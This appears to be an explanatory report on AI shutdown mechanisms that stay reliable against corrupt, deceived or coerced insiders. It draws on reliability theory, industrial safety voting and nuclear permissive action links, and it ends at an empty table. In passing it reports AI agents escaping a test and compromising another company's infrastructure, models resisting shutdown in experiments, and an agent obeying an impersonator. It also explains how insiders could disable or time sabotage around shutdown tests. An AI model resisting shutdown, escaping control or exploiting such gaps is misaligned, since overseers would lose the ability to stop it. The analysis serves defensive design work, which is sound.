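# Designing AI shutdown mechanisms that remain reliable when insiders are compromised

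## The two ways a shutdown mechanism can fail

An AI shutdown mechanism is any arrangement of devices, software, people and rules that can halt a running AI system. Newspapers and legislators usually call it a kill switch, as in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). In practice, several organisations, each in charge of part of the equipment, have to act on an order they have reason to believe is genuine, so the mechanism is more than the single device the name suggests. Any of the people who carry out the order might take a bribe, give in to a threat or be fooled by a forged order.

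A shutdown mechanism can fail in two opposite ways. A failure to stop occurs when the AI system keeps running after a legitimate shutdown order. A false stop occurs when the system shuts down without a legitimate order, because of an accident, a mistake or malice. Measures that prevent one failure tend to make the other more likely, a problem that the builders of nuclear weapons knew well.

### Why there is no single plug

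An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Developers usually create it by having it learn from data, which produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Engineers call this inference. During inference, chips combine a request with the weights to produce text or some other output.

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how Anthropic runs its Claude models in many places at once. Customers reach Claude through Anthropic's own interface, Amazon's cloud or Google's, and the models run on three kinds of chip. The models are too large for any one chip, so engineers spread them across tens of chips or more, and routing software sends each request to one of several pools of servers. The (2025) postmortem is about bugs that had degraded Claude's answers, but the dates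 of one repair are also relevant to shutdown. Engineers deployed a fix for a routing error on 4 September. It had reached Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud by 16 September, and was still being rolled out to Amazon's when Anthropic published the postmortem. An emergency order would presumably go out much faster than a routine repair, which needs checking on every platform, but it would still have to reach all the same places.

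*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can make plans, work through many steps and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, using websites or delegating tasks to other agents. The model inside the agent does not take these actions directly. *The Law of Stop* (2026), by the legal scholar Oren Perez, explains that a model asked to send an email only outputs a request. An ordinary program, which holds the credentials (passwords and digital keys) for the email account, sends the email. Whoever controls that program can therefore halt the agent, whatever the model outputs, by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. But the accounts are often on systems that belong to someone else, where instructions the agent has already sent and tasks it has scheduled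 remain in force after the model stops.

How hard it is to stop an AI system depends mostly on where it is running. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, whom Hall interviewed for *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), called a local cutoff "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, and a global one almost impossible. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly judges shutdown to be relatively straightforward as long as the AI systems remain inside data centres. Even there, according to Perez's analysis, the model's developer, the business that deploys it and the operator of the computers can each stop only part of an agentic system. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, cannot recall the copies. The user may have no control either. On the five-level autonomy scale that Staufer and colleagues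 use in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the user of a top-level agent can only observe.

"Stopped" is also a matter of degree. The bill in Congress lists throttling, disabling a capability, suspending and shutting down as separate measures but does not define them. The table gives a workable interpretation of each and adds locking the weights.

| Grade | What operators do | What is still possible |
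|---|---|---|
| Throttled | Slow the rate of inference or cut the system's share of computing power | The system acts, more slowly |
| Restricted | Disable one capability, one account or one agent's credentials | Everything else continues |
| Suspended | Halt inference but leave the servers loaded and ready | Anyone with the right access can resume quickly |
| Shut down | Remove the model from the servers and end users' access | Someone can load the stored weights again |
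| Weights locked | Put every known stored copy out of reach of the people who could load it | Copies that nobody knew of can still run |

Commercial products already work at the finer end of this scale. The software firm MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). At the coarse end, few people propose to destroy the weights. The bill would require a company under a shutdown order to keep them, along with the system's operating records, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) accepts that a system may survive in a contained state if it can no longer operate freely. Keeping the weights helps investigators and allows a legitimate restart, but a dishonest insider could also use them to restart the system.

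### What each error costs

When a shutdown mechanism fails to stop a system, the harm is whatever the system goes on to do. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped from an internal test compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were. No shutdown order failed in this case, because OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until four days later, but the incident shows what agents could keep doing if an order did fail.

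The clearest measurements of false stops come from outside AI. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned hospitals' internet-facing systems and detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which they had data. They examined 1,098 services that went down and judged that 239 dealt directly with patients, including fetal monitoring and access to medical images. Staff had to repair each affected computer in person. Most hospital services were back within six hours, but 43 were out for more than two days. The scans could not show whether any patients were harmed. A crashed computer is only an analogy for a withdrawn AI model, but a hospital tool that depends on one company's model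 would stop working just as suddenly in every hospital that uses it.

Perez illustrates the trade-off between the two errors with the emergency button on an escalator. Rescuers are more likely to press a conspicuous button, but so are pranksters. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a Boston-area station and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. Washington's transit authority had once avoided publicising such buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall, but it ordered prominent signs after an escalator strangled a rider.

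### The always/never dilemma

The same conflict had far higher stakes with nuclear weapons. Political leaders wanted weapons that would always be available when they gave the order, even after a surprise attack, and that would never go off by accident or without proper authority. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), his history of the custody of American nuclear weapons, and the term has become standard. Scott Sagan adopted it in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and concluded that the military commands, which had to meet both demands, had been "asked to do the impossible". He thought they had done better than anyone should have expected, though worse than the public knew.

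Pre-delegation shows how the two demands conflict. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) describes how American presidents from Eisenhower to Ford gave up to seven senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in defined emergencies. This was meant to ensure a response, the "always" demand, even if an attack killed the president or cut communications. For this to work, each commander needed everything required to issue a valid order alone, and a coded lock that only Washington could open would have defeated the purpose. As Feaver and Geers point out, such a commander could also make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone further down the chain. Preventing unauthorised use, the "never" demand, therefore depended on the integrity of a few officers.

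They add a third demand, civilian control, which sometimes made the other two harder to reconcile. For AI, the corresponding question is whose orders count as legitimate. Someone has to settle that before a mechanism can carry out every legitimate order and resist all others.

### Guarding activation and guarding deactivation

A nuclear weapon is safe while it sits idle in a bunker or silo, and its controls govern activation. AI shutdown controls instead govern the deactivation of a service that is already running, with customers connected and agents at work. This difference affects every comparison between the two fields.

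A safeguard that prevents nuclear accidents can make an AI system harder to shut down. Suppose that two officers must both consent before a weapon can fire. If one refuses, out of conscience or because a foreign power has paid for the refusal, the weapon does not fire. The country may have lost its ability to retaliate, but nothing has exploded. Now suppose that two executives must both consent before engineers can shut down an AI system. If one refuses, the dangerous system keeps running. Extra locks and signatures protected the world from the worst nuclear accident. On a shutdown mechanism, they protect against false stops but give more people the power to cause a failure to stop.

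A designer can try to reverse this by making the system stop when it receives no signal. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip might need a message from the authorities every minute to keep operating. Such permission-to-run designs restore something like the weapon's state of rest, since a broken cable or an absent official now halts the system. Many chemical plants already have automatic controls that move the process towards a safe state when power or signal fails. But engineers have to work out beforehand what that safe state is, because an abrupt halt can itself cause an explosion or a toxic release. A hospital or a power grid that relies on an AI service needs the same preparation, because without it a missed message can cause a false stop that harms people.

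Nuclear weapons and computer systems also differ in how much they have been tested in practice. Feaver and Geers observe that, apart from the two bombs dropped on Japan, the American military prepared for nuclear war but never fought one, whereas computer networks are under some form of attack nearly all the time. Nobody ever fully tested the nuclear "always". The operators of an AI service can rehearse by actually shutting it down, and their adversaries can probe the shutdown mechanism every day.

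### Insiders and what they can do

An insider is a person or AI agent with legitimate access to the shutdown mechanism or to the system it controls. Insiders include engineers who can change the software, executives who can approve or countermand an order, auditors whom others rely on to certify that the mechanism works, and officials with the legal power to order a stop or permit a restart. Cloud operators are also insiders. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that compute providers can suspend the hardware a model depends on, while the AI company can revoke access to the model. AI agents are the newest insiders. Companies already use AI systems to monitor other AI systems and alert staff when something looks wrong, so part of the mechanism may run on a model much like the one it is supposed to halt.

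An insider is compromised when they act against the mechanism's purpose, whether they are corrupt, deceived or coerced. Such an insider can do four things.

The simplest way for an insider to block a shutdown is to refuse to act. An engineer might ignore the order, or a cloud operator might stall by asking for one more document. Refusal is hard to tell from honest caution, and insiders may refuse without being bribed. Hall quotes Vermeer's view that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", because a shutdown loses a company money and weakens its competitive position.

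An insider can also disable the mechanism beforehand. This is harder to catch than refusal, since nothing looks wrong until somebody gives the order. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant, and only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. It was designed to reprogram the safety controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. Perez, who recounts the case, does not suggest that an insider planted the malware, but someone with a maintenance login could have done so more easily.

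A false stop happens when someone triggers the mechanism wrongly, and the insider who does so may mean well. In one documented case that Perez cites, an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges because a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's told it to. The agent was following instructions but had no reliable way to tell whose instructions it should follow.

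Finally, an insider can restart the system after a proper shutdown, or run a copy of the weights somewhere else. Either is a delayed failure to stop. Designers who focus on the moment of shutdown can easily overlook this risk, and Perez finds that lawmakers have almost entirely neglected the conditions for reopening in current provisions on stopping AI.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

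No one has published a trial of an AI shutdown mechanism against a full set of hostile insiders, so the evidence has to come from neighbouring fields. Reliability theory, the mathematics of systems built from fallible parts, can show exactly how dividing the power to stop changes the odds of each error, but the odds that a given engineer is corrupt, or that two engineers will be corrupt for the same reason, have to come from elsewhere. The declassified nuclear record shows what people built when they took both errors seriously, but it is incomplete. Feaver and Geers call the record on pre-delegation "murky and filled with holes".

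Accident reports show combinations of faults that no designer foresaw, and insider cases show how trusted people behave. Both leave out whatever nobody noticed, so neither can reliably show how often such events happen. Experiments on AI models show that a model can resist shutdown under some conditions. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would, because the dilemmas are artificial and the models often suspect a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, which concluded for this reason that its own tests of one Claude model were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

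Shutdowns at AI companies are the most direct evidence about real systems at full scale, but the companies wrote many of the accounts. Engineering proposals describe what someone could build, often before anyone has attacked a working version. Legal texts specify who may order a shutdown and the penalty for disobeying, but whether the servers then shut down depends on equipment and people.

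## What reliability theory says about dividing the power to shut down

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces one of the founding ideas of reliability theory to John von Neumann, who in 1956 was trying to build a dependable computer out of thousands of undependable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting whatever answer most of them gave, so that the whole could be more reliable than any of its parts. Much the same arithmetic applies when the parts are people who hold the keys to a shutdown mechanism.

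A key-holder is a person or body whose approval counts towards a shutdown or restart order. Under a k-of-n rule, an order takes effect only when at least k of the n key-holders approve it.

### Three key-holders, three rules

Suppose each key-holder fails to respond to a legitimate order with probability q, perhaps because they are asleep or unconvinced, and approves a false order, such as a forged message, with probability p. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

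The system fails to stop if so many holders fail to respond that fewer than k remain, which means at least n − k + 1 of them. It stops falsely if at least k approve a false order. The two probabilities are therefore:

- Failure to stop = Σ C(n, j) q^j (1 − q)^(n − j), summed over j from n − k + 1 to n
- False stop = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. With three holders, q = 0.1 and p = 0.01, a system under a 2-of-3 rule fails to stop if exactly two holders fail to respond (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027) or all three do (0.001), a total probability of 0.028.

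| Rule | Failure to stop, per legitimate order | False stop, per false order |
|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1-of-3 | 0.001 | 0.0297 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.028 | 0.0003 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.271 | 0.000001 |

With three holders, each additional required signature makes a false stop at least about 100 times less likely but a failure to stop 10 to 30 times more likely. This trade-off is the always/never dilemma. Dividing the power to stop can ease it, provided that the holders really are independent. A 2-of-3 rule makes both errors less likely than they are with a single holder, whereas 1-of-3 and 3-of-3 each reduce one error and increase the other.

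The best rule depends on how harmful each error is and how often each kind of order arrives. Moving from 2-of-3 to 1-of-3 prevents 0.027 failures to stop per legitimate order and adds about 0.029 false stops per false order. If the two kinds of order are equally common, the looser rule is better when a failure to stop does at least about 10 per cent more harm than a false stop. If there are a hundred false orders for every legitimate one, a failure to stop has to be more than a hundred times as harmful for the looser rule to be better.

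### Insiders who refuse or approve on purpose

Honest mistakes are easier to handle than collusion. If b of the key-holders are compromised and working together, they can refuse a legitimate order and later approve a false one, so the rule has to withstand both.

To prevent the b insiders from causing a false stop by themselves, the rule must require at least one approval from outside their group, so the threshold k must exceed b. To prevent them from blocking a legitimate stop, the honest holders must be able to reach the threshold without them, so n − b must be at least k. Since k is at least b + 1, the total number of holders n must be at least 2b + 1. The smallest group that can tolerate one corrupt holder has three holders and a threshold of two, and tolerating two corrupt holders takes five holders and a threshold of three.

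Some honest holders may also be on a plane or cut off by a network failure. If c of them may be unreachable, n − b − c must still be at least k, and the minimum n rises to 2b + c + 1.

These conditions ensure that corrupt insiders cannot decide the outcome alone. The honest holders can still make mistakes, though, and the system tolerates fewer of them when an insider is corrupt. The next table keeps the same q and p for the two honest holders and makes the third corrupt.

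| Rule | Failure to stop if the insider refuses | False stop if the insider approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 0.01 | Certain |
| 2-of-3 | 0.19 | 0.0199 |
| 3-of-3 | Certain | 0.0001 |

Only 2-of-3 works in both columns, as expected from the 2b + 1 condition. Yet its figures are about twice as bad as those of one honest holder acting alone, because a legitimate stop needs both honest people to respond and a false stop needs only one to be fooled. Adding a fourth holder while keeping the threshold at two, which satisfies 2b + c + 1 with b = c = 1, cuts the probability of failing to stop from 0.19 to 0.028 and raises the probability of a false stop only to 0.0297.

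Cryptographers arrived at the same arithmetic when they asked how to protect a secret key. Spare copies guard against loss but make theft easier. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) solved this by splitting the key into n pieces, any k of which can rebuild it. With n = 2k − 1, the owner can lose k − 1 pieces and still recover the key, while an opponent who steals k − 1 of the remaining pieces cannot. Shamir also described a company that signs its cheques digitally. Giving every executive a copy of the signing key is convenient but makes misuse easy, while requiring all of them to cooperate on each cheque is safer but clumsy.

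Engineers can now build such rules into software. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, has called for public submissions of threshold schemes, which divide operations such as signing and decryption among several parties. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) applies k-of-n signatures to orders that halt AI agents. In one test, an attacker with one genuine key forged a second signature. In another, the attacker submitted the same signature twice. The software accepted neither in 1,000 events. These tests confirm that the program counts signatures correctly, but they do not measure how hard it would be to bribe or deceive a second key-holder. Thieves have also got past multi-signature rules without stealing any keys, by tampering with the software that showed all the signatories what they were signing.

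### When silence stops the system

Suppose a permission-to-run design keeps the AI system running only if at least k of n holders renew its authorisation. Then any n − k + 1 holders can stop it by withholding their renewals, and k corrupt holders can keep it running even if everyone else wants it stopped. In effect, this is a stop rule with a threshold of n − k + 1 in which failing to renew counts as a vote to stop.

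The numerical conditions stay the same. Corrupt holders alone cannot keep the system running if k exceeds b, and they alone cannot shut it down if n − b − c is at least k, even with c honest holders out of reach. But absent holders now cause a false stop instead of a failure to stop, and holders who renew when they should not cause a failure to stop. With the figures used above and a 2-of-3 renewal rule, the probability is 0.028 for a false stop and 0.0003 for a failure to stop.

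The 0.028 chance of a false stop applies to each renewal, so daily renewals would produce about ten false stops a year. Nitzberg suggests sending each chip a message every minute, which would require over half a million renewals a year. Only automated key-holders could supply that many. To keep false stops below about one a year, each of three automated key-holders could miss at most one message in 1,250, and their misses would have to be independent.

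Permissions that last longer reduce the problem but delay a shutdown. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips that need licences, recommends licences that last for days so that operators have time to repair a broken network. A chip with a fresh licence could keep running for days after the holders decided to stop it.

As with renewal, k corrupt holders are enough to approve a restart after a shutdown. A designer can set a higher threshold for restart orders than for stop orders, because a missing signature while the system is off only prolongs the outage.

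### How industrial plants vote on a shutdown

Engineers at chemical plants and oil platforms have dealt with this trade-off for decades. The automatic shutdown systems there consist of sensors, a logic unit that reads them, and valves or switches that bring the process to a safe state. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for the process industries. Engineers measure the two errors separately, as the probability of failure on demand (the chance that the system will not act when needed) and the spurious trip rate (how often it acts when not needed).

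The standards pay less attention to spurious trips than to failures to trip. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) notes that IEC 61511 requires a maximum spurious trip rate for every safety function, yet neither standard gives a formula for calculating one, and many engineers are unfamiliar with the idea. Spurious trips interrupt production, and operators who have seen too many stop trusting the system and may bypass it, sometimes permanently. The same could happen to an AI shutdown mechanism. After several false stops, staff would have a legitimate reason to ask to disable it, and a dishonest insider could make the same request without attracting suspicion.

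Ye gives the example of two valves on one pipeline. Closing either valve stops the flow, so in an emergency each backs up the other. But either valve can also close by mistake, so the second valve doubles the rate of spurious trips. In general, if any M of N components can trigger a shutdown, preventing a false one requires that at least N − M + 1 of them not act spuriously. With five sensors and a threshold of two, that means four sensors. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, describe the tradeoff for designs in which one component suffices: "the more safe, the more prone to spurious activations". The conversion is easy to get wrong. Ye found that a technical report from the ISA, an American automation society, had the wrong formula for two-out-of-four voting.

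Two-out-of-three voting is a common compromise, for the reason the first table shows. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* explains that if one unit is stuck voting for a shutdown, either of the other two can trigger one, and if it is stuck voting against, the other two must agree. The plant keeps working in both cases, with less margin for another failure. A corrupt key-holder has the same effect as a stuck unit, but can choose whether to vote for or against a shutdown.

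Voting protects only the stage at which the vote takes place. In one of Ye's examples, a system that trips when pressure reaches 48 bar has three pressure sensors with two-out-of-three voting and two valves, either of which is enough, but a single logic unit sits between them. If that unit fails, the extra sensors and valves don't help. Downer finds the same weakness in aircraft, where the devices that detect a failure and switch to a backup are often single points of failure. The equivalent in an AI shutdown mechanism is the program that counts the approvals and sends the command, because an insider who can alter it does not need anyone's key.

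The last stage is harder for AI than for a pipeline, because a company that runs its model on three cloud platforms has to stop it on all three. If each platform fails to carry out the order with probability 0.01, the chance that at least one keeps running the model is 0.0297. Combined with the 0.028 chance that a 2-of-3 vote fails to order the shutdown, this brings the overall probability of failure to about 0.057, roughly double that of the vote alone.

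### Why an untested switch decays

A shutdown switch is almost never used, so it can break without anyone noticing. Downer gives the example of the Boeing 737's rudder control, which had a reserve part that the aircraft rarely used. In 1995, the American aviation regulator objected that this part could fail silently and leave the aircraft "a single failure away from disaster" for long periods.

Suppose such failures occur at a constant rate λ, and engineers test the switch at intervals of length T and repair any fault they find. Shortly after a test, the switch almost certainly works. At time t after the test, the chance that it has failed is approximately λt, as long as λt is small. The average over the interval is about λT/2. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* also describes this average as the fraction of time the safety function is unavailable.

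If a switch breaks on average once in ten years, its average probability of failure on demand is 0.05 with a yearly test and about 0.004 with a monthly test. If nobody tests it for ten years, there is a 63 per cent chance that it is broken by the end. Testing the switch twice as often lowers the average probability of failure as much as buying one that breaks half as often.

When there are several switches, the timing of their tests affects the chance that all of them have failed. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) distinguishes synchronous tests, in which engineers check every component at once, from staggered ones. If either of two switches is sufficient and engineers test both on the same day each year, the chance of an undetected failure peaks in both just before the next test. The average chance that both have failed independently is λ²T²/3, or 0.0033 in the example.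 Testing them six months apart reduces it to 0.0021 without adding tests.

The Association's method also accounts for faults that a test does not reveal. If key-holders approve a shutdown in a drill but nobody disconnects a server, the drill tests the people but not the final stage. Faults in the server controls may therefore build up undetected through years of such drills.

### When one cause defeats several key-holders

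The calculations so far multiply failure probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Downer shows why this multiplication is tempting. If one component fails with probability 0.0001, two appear to fail together with probability 0.00000001, so an engineer can claim a ten-thousandfold improvement without testing anything.

Aviation has supplied famous counterexamples. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought this so improbable that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the debris cut all three of its hydraulic systems. Yellman (2006) distinguishes external causes that strike several components at once, like the ash, from cascades, in which one component's failure damages others, as the exploding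 engine did. On the first Ariane 5 rocket, the guidance computer shut down because a number was too large for its software to handle. It passed control to an identical backup, which had shut down for the same reason milliseconds earlier.

A common-cause failure is one event that defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. The beta-factor model is the usual way to calculate its effect. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a cause that affects every component, and that the rest are independent. If β is 0.05 and each of the three key-holders approves a false order with probability 0.01, the shared cause produces a false stop with probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Independent mistakes produce one with probability of about 3 × 0.0095², or 0.00027. The shared cause, such as a forgery good enough to fool anyone, therefore accounts for more false stops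 than independent mistakes do.

Requiring a third signature does not solve this. Under a 3-of-3 rule, independent errors almost vanish, but the 0.0005 from shared causes remains, so the true figure is about 500 times the one in the first table. The company would also still fail to stop the system on more than a quarter of legitimate orders. Under 2-of-3, shared causes raise the probability of failing to stop only from 0.028 to 0.030, because individual absences are so common. Shared causes matter most when individual errors are rare. With β at 0.05, they cause most of the errors in a 2-of-3 vote once the individual error rate falls below about 0.018.

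A β of 0.05 may be too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with staff. They recommended values between 11 and 20 per cent, compared with 5 to 7 in the industry's data handbook. For emergency shutdown valves, the figure rose from 5 per cent to 12. Results varied widely, and some installations had no common-cause failures in certain equipment. At β = 0.15, the shared part of the key-holders' false stops would be 0.0015, seven times the independent part.

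Nobody has measured β for people who hold shutdown keys. Three executives of one company share a legal department and a stake in the share price, so their refusals are probably less independent than the corrosion of three valves. The basic model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause always affects everyone. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* describes a refinement that adds a correction for each voting arrangement.

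AI key-holders could be more likely than human ones to fail together. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) warns that several models can share a hidden vulnerability, and that one compromised tool interface can mislead all of them at once. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) likewise finds that failures are more correlated among AI systems than among human employees.

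Mixing people and AI helps only if they reach their judgements separately. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) models safety reviewers who read an AI system's findings before looking for problems themselves, and who then tend to search where it has already searched. In its worked example, a reviewer working alone finds 85 per cent of the problems. If the AI finds less than 74 per cent, the reviewer does worse with its help than without it. These values are assumed, not measured, but the example suggests that key-holders should not all base their decisions on one AI-written briefing.

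### Sagan's case against adding guards

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards around American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that more guards could reduce security. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints the core of the argument, which has three parts.

Sagan begins with common causes of failure. A second aircraft engine can keep the plane flying if the first one stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Likewise, each guard added to a security force might be a traitor. Suppose each key-holder has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt and any one of them can stop the system. Going from three holders to ten raises the chance of having at least one traitor from 3 per cent to almost 10 per cent.

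People also make less effort when they know that others are on duty, which Sagan calls social shirking. Unlike machines, key-holders know they have backups. If each of three holders becomes twice as likely to ignore an order because they assume a colleague will answer it, q rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the probability of failing to stop under 2-of-3 rises from 0.028 to 0.104. That is slightly worse than the 0.1 for one conscientious holder alone.

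Finally, a backup can encourage people to take greater risks. Sagan's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The rocket joint that failed in 1986 had two rubber seals. Four senior managers at the manufacturer had supported postponing the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds after an official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold had stiffened both. Trust in a kill switch might lead an AI company to release a model it would otherwise hold back.

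Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that these effects exist but questioned their size. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one effective guard is enough, security peaks at about 84 per cent with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current value. Security then peaks at about 92 per cent with five guards and declines slowly. No public data showed which curve was closer to the truth.

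Larger numbers can also make people more reliable. Bunn notes that guards who expect to be outgunned say they would run, but that a bigger force might stand and fight. Likewise, an executive afraid to take sole blame for a costly shutdown might sign if two others did. More staff also make a two-person rule practical, which answers much of Sagan's point about traitors. With ten key-holders, requiring two to act instead of one cuts the chance that enough are corrupt to cause a false stop from almost 10 per cent to about 0.4 per cent.

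In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. Infiltration made security fall as the guard force grew, and shirking made the fall worse. Overconfidence did not cause a decline by itself but left the system more exposed to infiltration. But the simulation held the capacity to supervise guards constant as their numbers rose, so it mainly shows what happens when vetting fails to keep up with hiring.

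Diversifying the key-holders and testing them are the practical answers to the problems Sagan raised. Key-holders who have different employers and receive orders through different channels share fewer causes of failure. Unannounced drills reveal who does not answer. Bunn recommended using mock attacks on nuclear plants to measure how guards' performance changes with their number, and an AI company could test its key-holders the same way, using forged and genuine shutdown orders. Neither remedy brings β to zero, and a drill cannot show how someone will behave when real money is at stake.

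### Corruption is not random

The formulas treat errors as random. Bunn observes that security differs from safety in this respect, because the designer faces intelligent people who may think of something the designer did not. A briber who wants to cause a false stop will seek out the k key-holders who are cheapest to corrupt. Blocking a legitimate stop requires the n − k + 1 cheapest. Adding a fourth holder to a 2-of-3 rule without changing the threshold makes blocking more expensive, since it now takes three people instead of two. It can also make a false stop cheaper, if the newcomer is easier to corrupt than the others.

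Deliberate sabotage also makes the average of λT/2 unreliable, because it assumes that a switch is equally likely to break at any time. An insider who knows the test schedule can disable the switch the day after the annual test and repair it the day before the next. The switch then passes every test but is out of service for almost the whole year. More frequent tests help against this only if the insider cannot predict them.

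The mathematics also cannot determine b, the number of corrupt insiders to plan for. Nuclear regulators make a similar choice when they set the design basis threat, the size of the attacking force a plant must be able to defeat. Bunn describes that choice as inevitably political, since it weighs what operators must spend against the risk that society will accept. Whoever sets b for an AI shutdown mechanism makes the same kind of choice, and 2b + 1 is only the smallest number of key-holders consistent with it.

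## How nuclear weapons were locked and made safe: the declassified engineering record

The first insiders American weapon designers planned for were allied pilots in aircraft loaded with American bombs. In December 1960 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Congress's nuclear oversight committee, toured weapon sites in Europe with Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) retells Agnew's memory of one airbase, where a young American soldier guarded German fighter-bombers that stood ready with nuclear weapons aboard. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots ran out and took off without permission. The soldier was unsure, so Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs.

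The committee's members also asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the weapons on allied aircraft, according to a National Security Archive briefing that OpEdNews republished in 2020.

### From safety switch to lock

The technical answer came from a switch designed for another purpose. William Stevens worked on weapon safety for three decades, much of that time at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, explains that Sandia was fitting warheads with switches that closed only when they sensed the conditions of a real flight, such as strong acceleration. Soldiers carry demolition charges into place, so those charges never experience such distinctive conditions. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had therefore invented a switch that closed when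 it received a set series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. Agnew had heard about it at a routine briefing, and after the European tour he realised that the same switch could keep a weapon unusable until somebody sent the right code.

The armed services resisted the locks. Three high-level committees studied the idea during 1961, and some of the studies recommended against any locks on the ground that ordinary security was enough. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first. The services also insisted on changing the device's name from Sandia's "Prescribed Action Link" to "Permissive Action Link".

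On 6 June 1962, President Kennedy committed the government, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), to buying permissive action links, or PALs, for all the nuclear weapons it sent to NATO commands. He relied on a review by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four things a lock might do, in increasing order of difficulty. It might stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal requirement of American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a battle, or make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it. Wiesner thought that existing precautions went some way towards the first. The fourth would need weapons that destroyed themselves when tampered with, which nobody had built yet.

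Wiesner priced five programmes. The smallest, at $2.9 million, covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. Kennedy chose the largest, at $23.4 million, which covered every nuclear weapon in the European theatre, including those on American aircraft carriers.

Wiesner answered the objection that locks would make weapons less reliable by saying that the equipment was simple and left the weapon itself as reliable as before. The weak point was getting the code to the crew. He argued that any headquarters able to transmit an order to fire could transmit the code with it. If circumstances demanded, a commander could release the code to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the readiness and control that existed before the lock. That concession made the policy easier to accept, but the lock's protection depends on where the code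 is kept, because an officer who holds both the weapon and its code can misuse it as freely as if there were no lock.

The services' worries were partly justified. Stevens reports that the batteries and chargers for the early PALs developed reliability problems in Europe, and that Sandia engineers who went there to fix them met extreme resentment. Installation was also slow. *Building the Bombs* (Loeber 2002) dates the first delivery of PAL hardware, for the Jupiter missile, to 1961. In 1974, when two NATO members fought each other, the American defence secretary learned that many short-range weapons in Europe still had no PAL. Installation took two more years to complete.

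### How a permissive action link works

In the typical system that Loeber describes, the lock is a motor-driven electrical switch inside the weapon. While the switch is open, the arming signal cannot pass. The president's order travels down the chain of command to the officer in charge of the weapon system, who tells the crew to enter the code on a controller on the ground or in the aircraft. If the code is right, the motor closes the switch, and the crew can then arm the weapon as a separate step before launching or dropping it.

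Successive models added functions as well as digits.

| Type | Code length | Main features |
|---|---|---|
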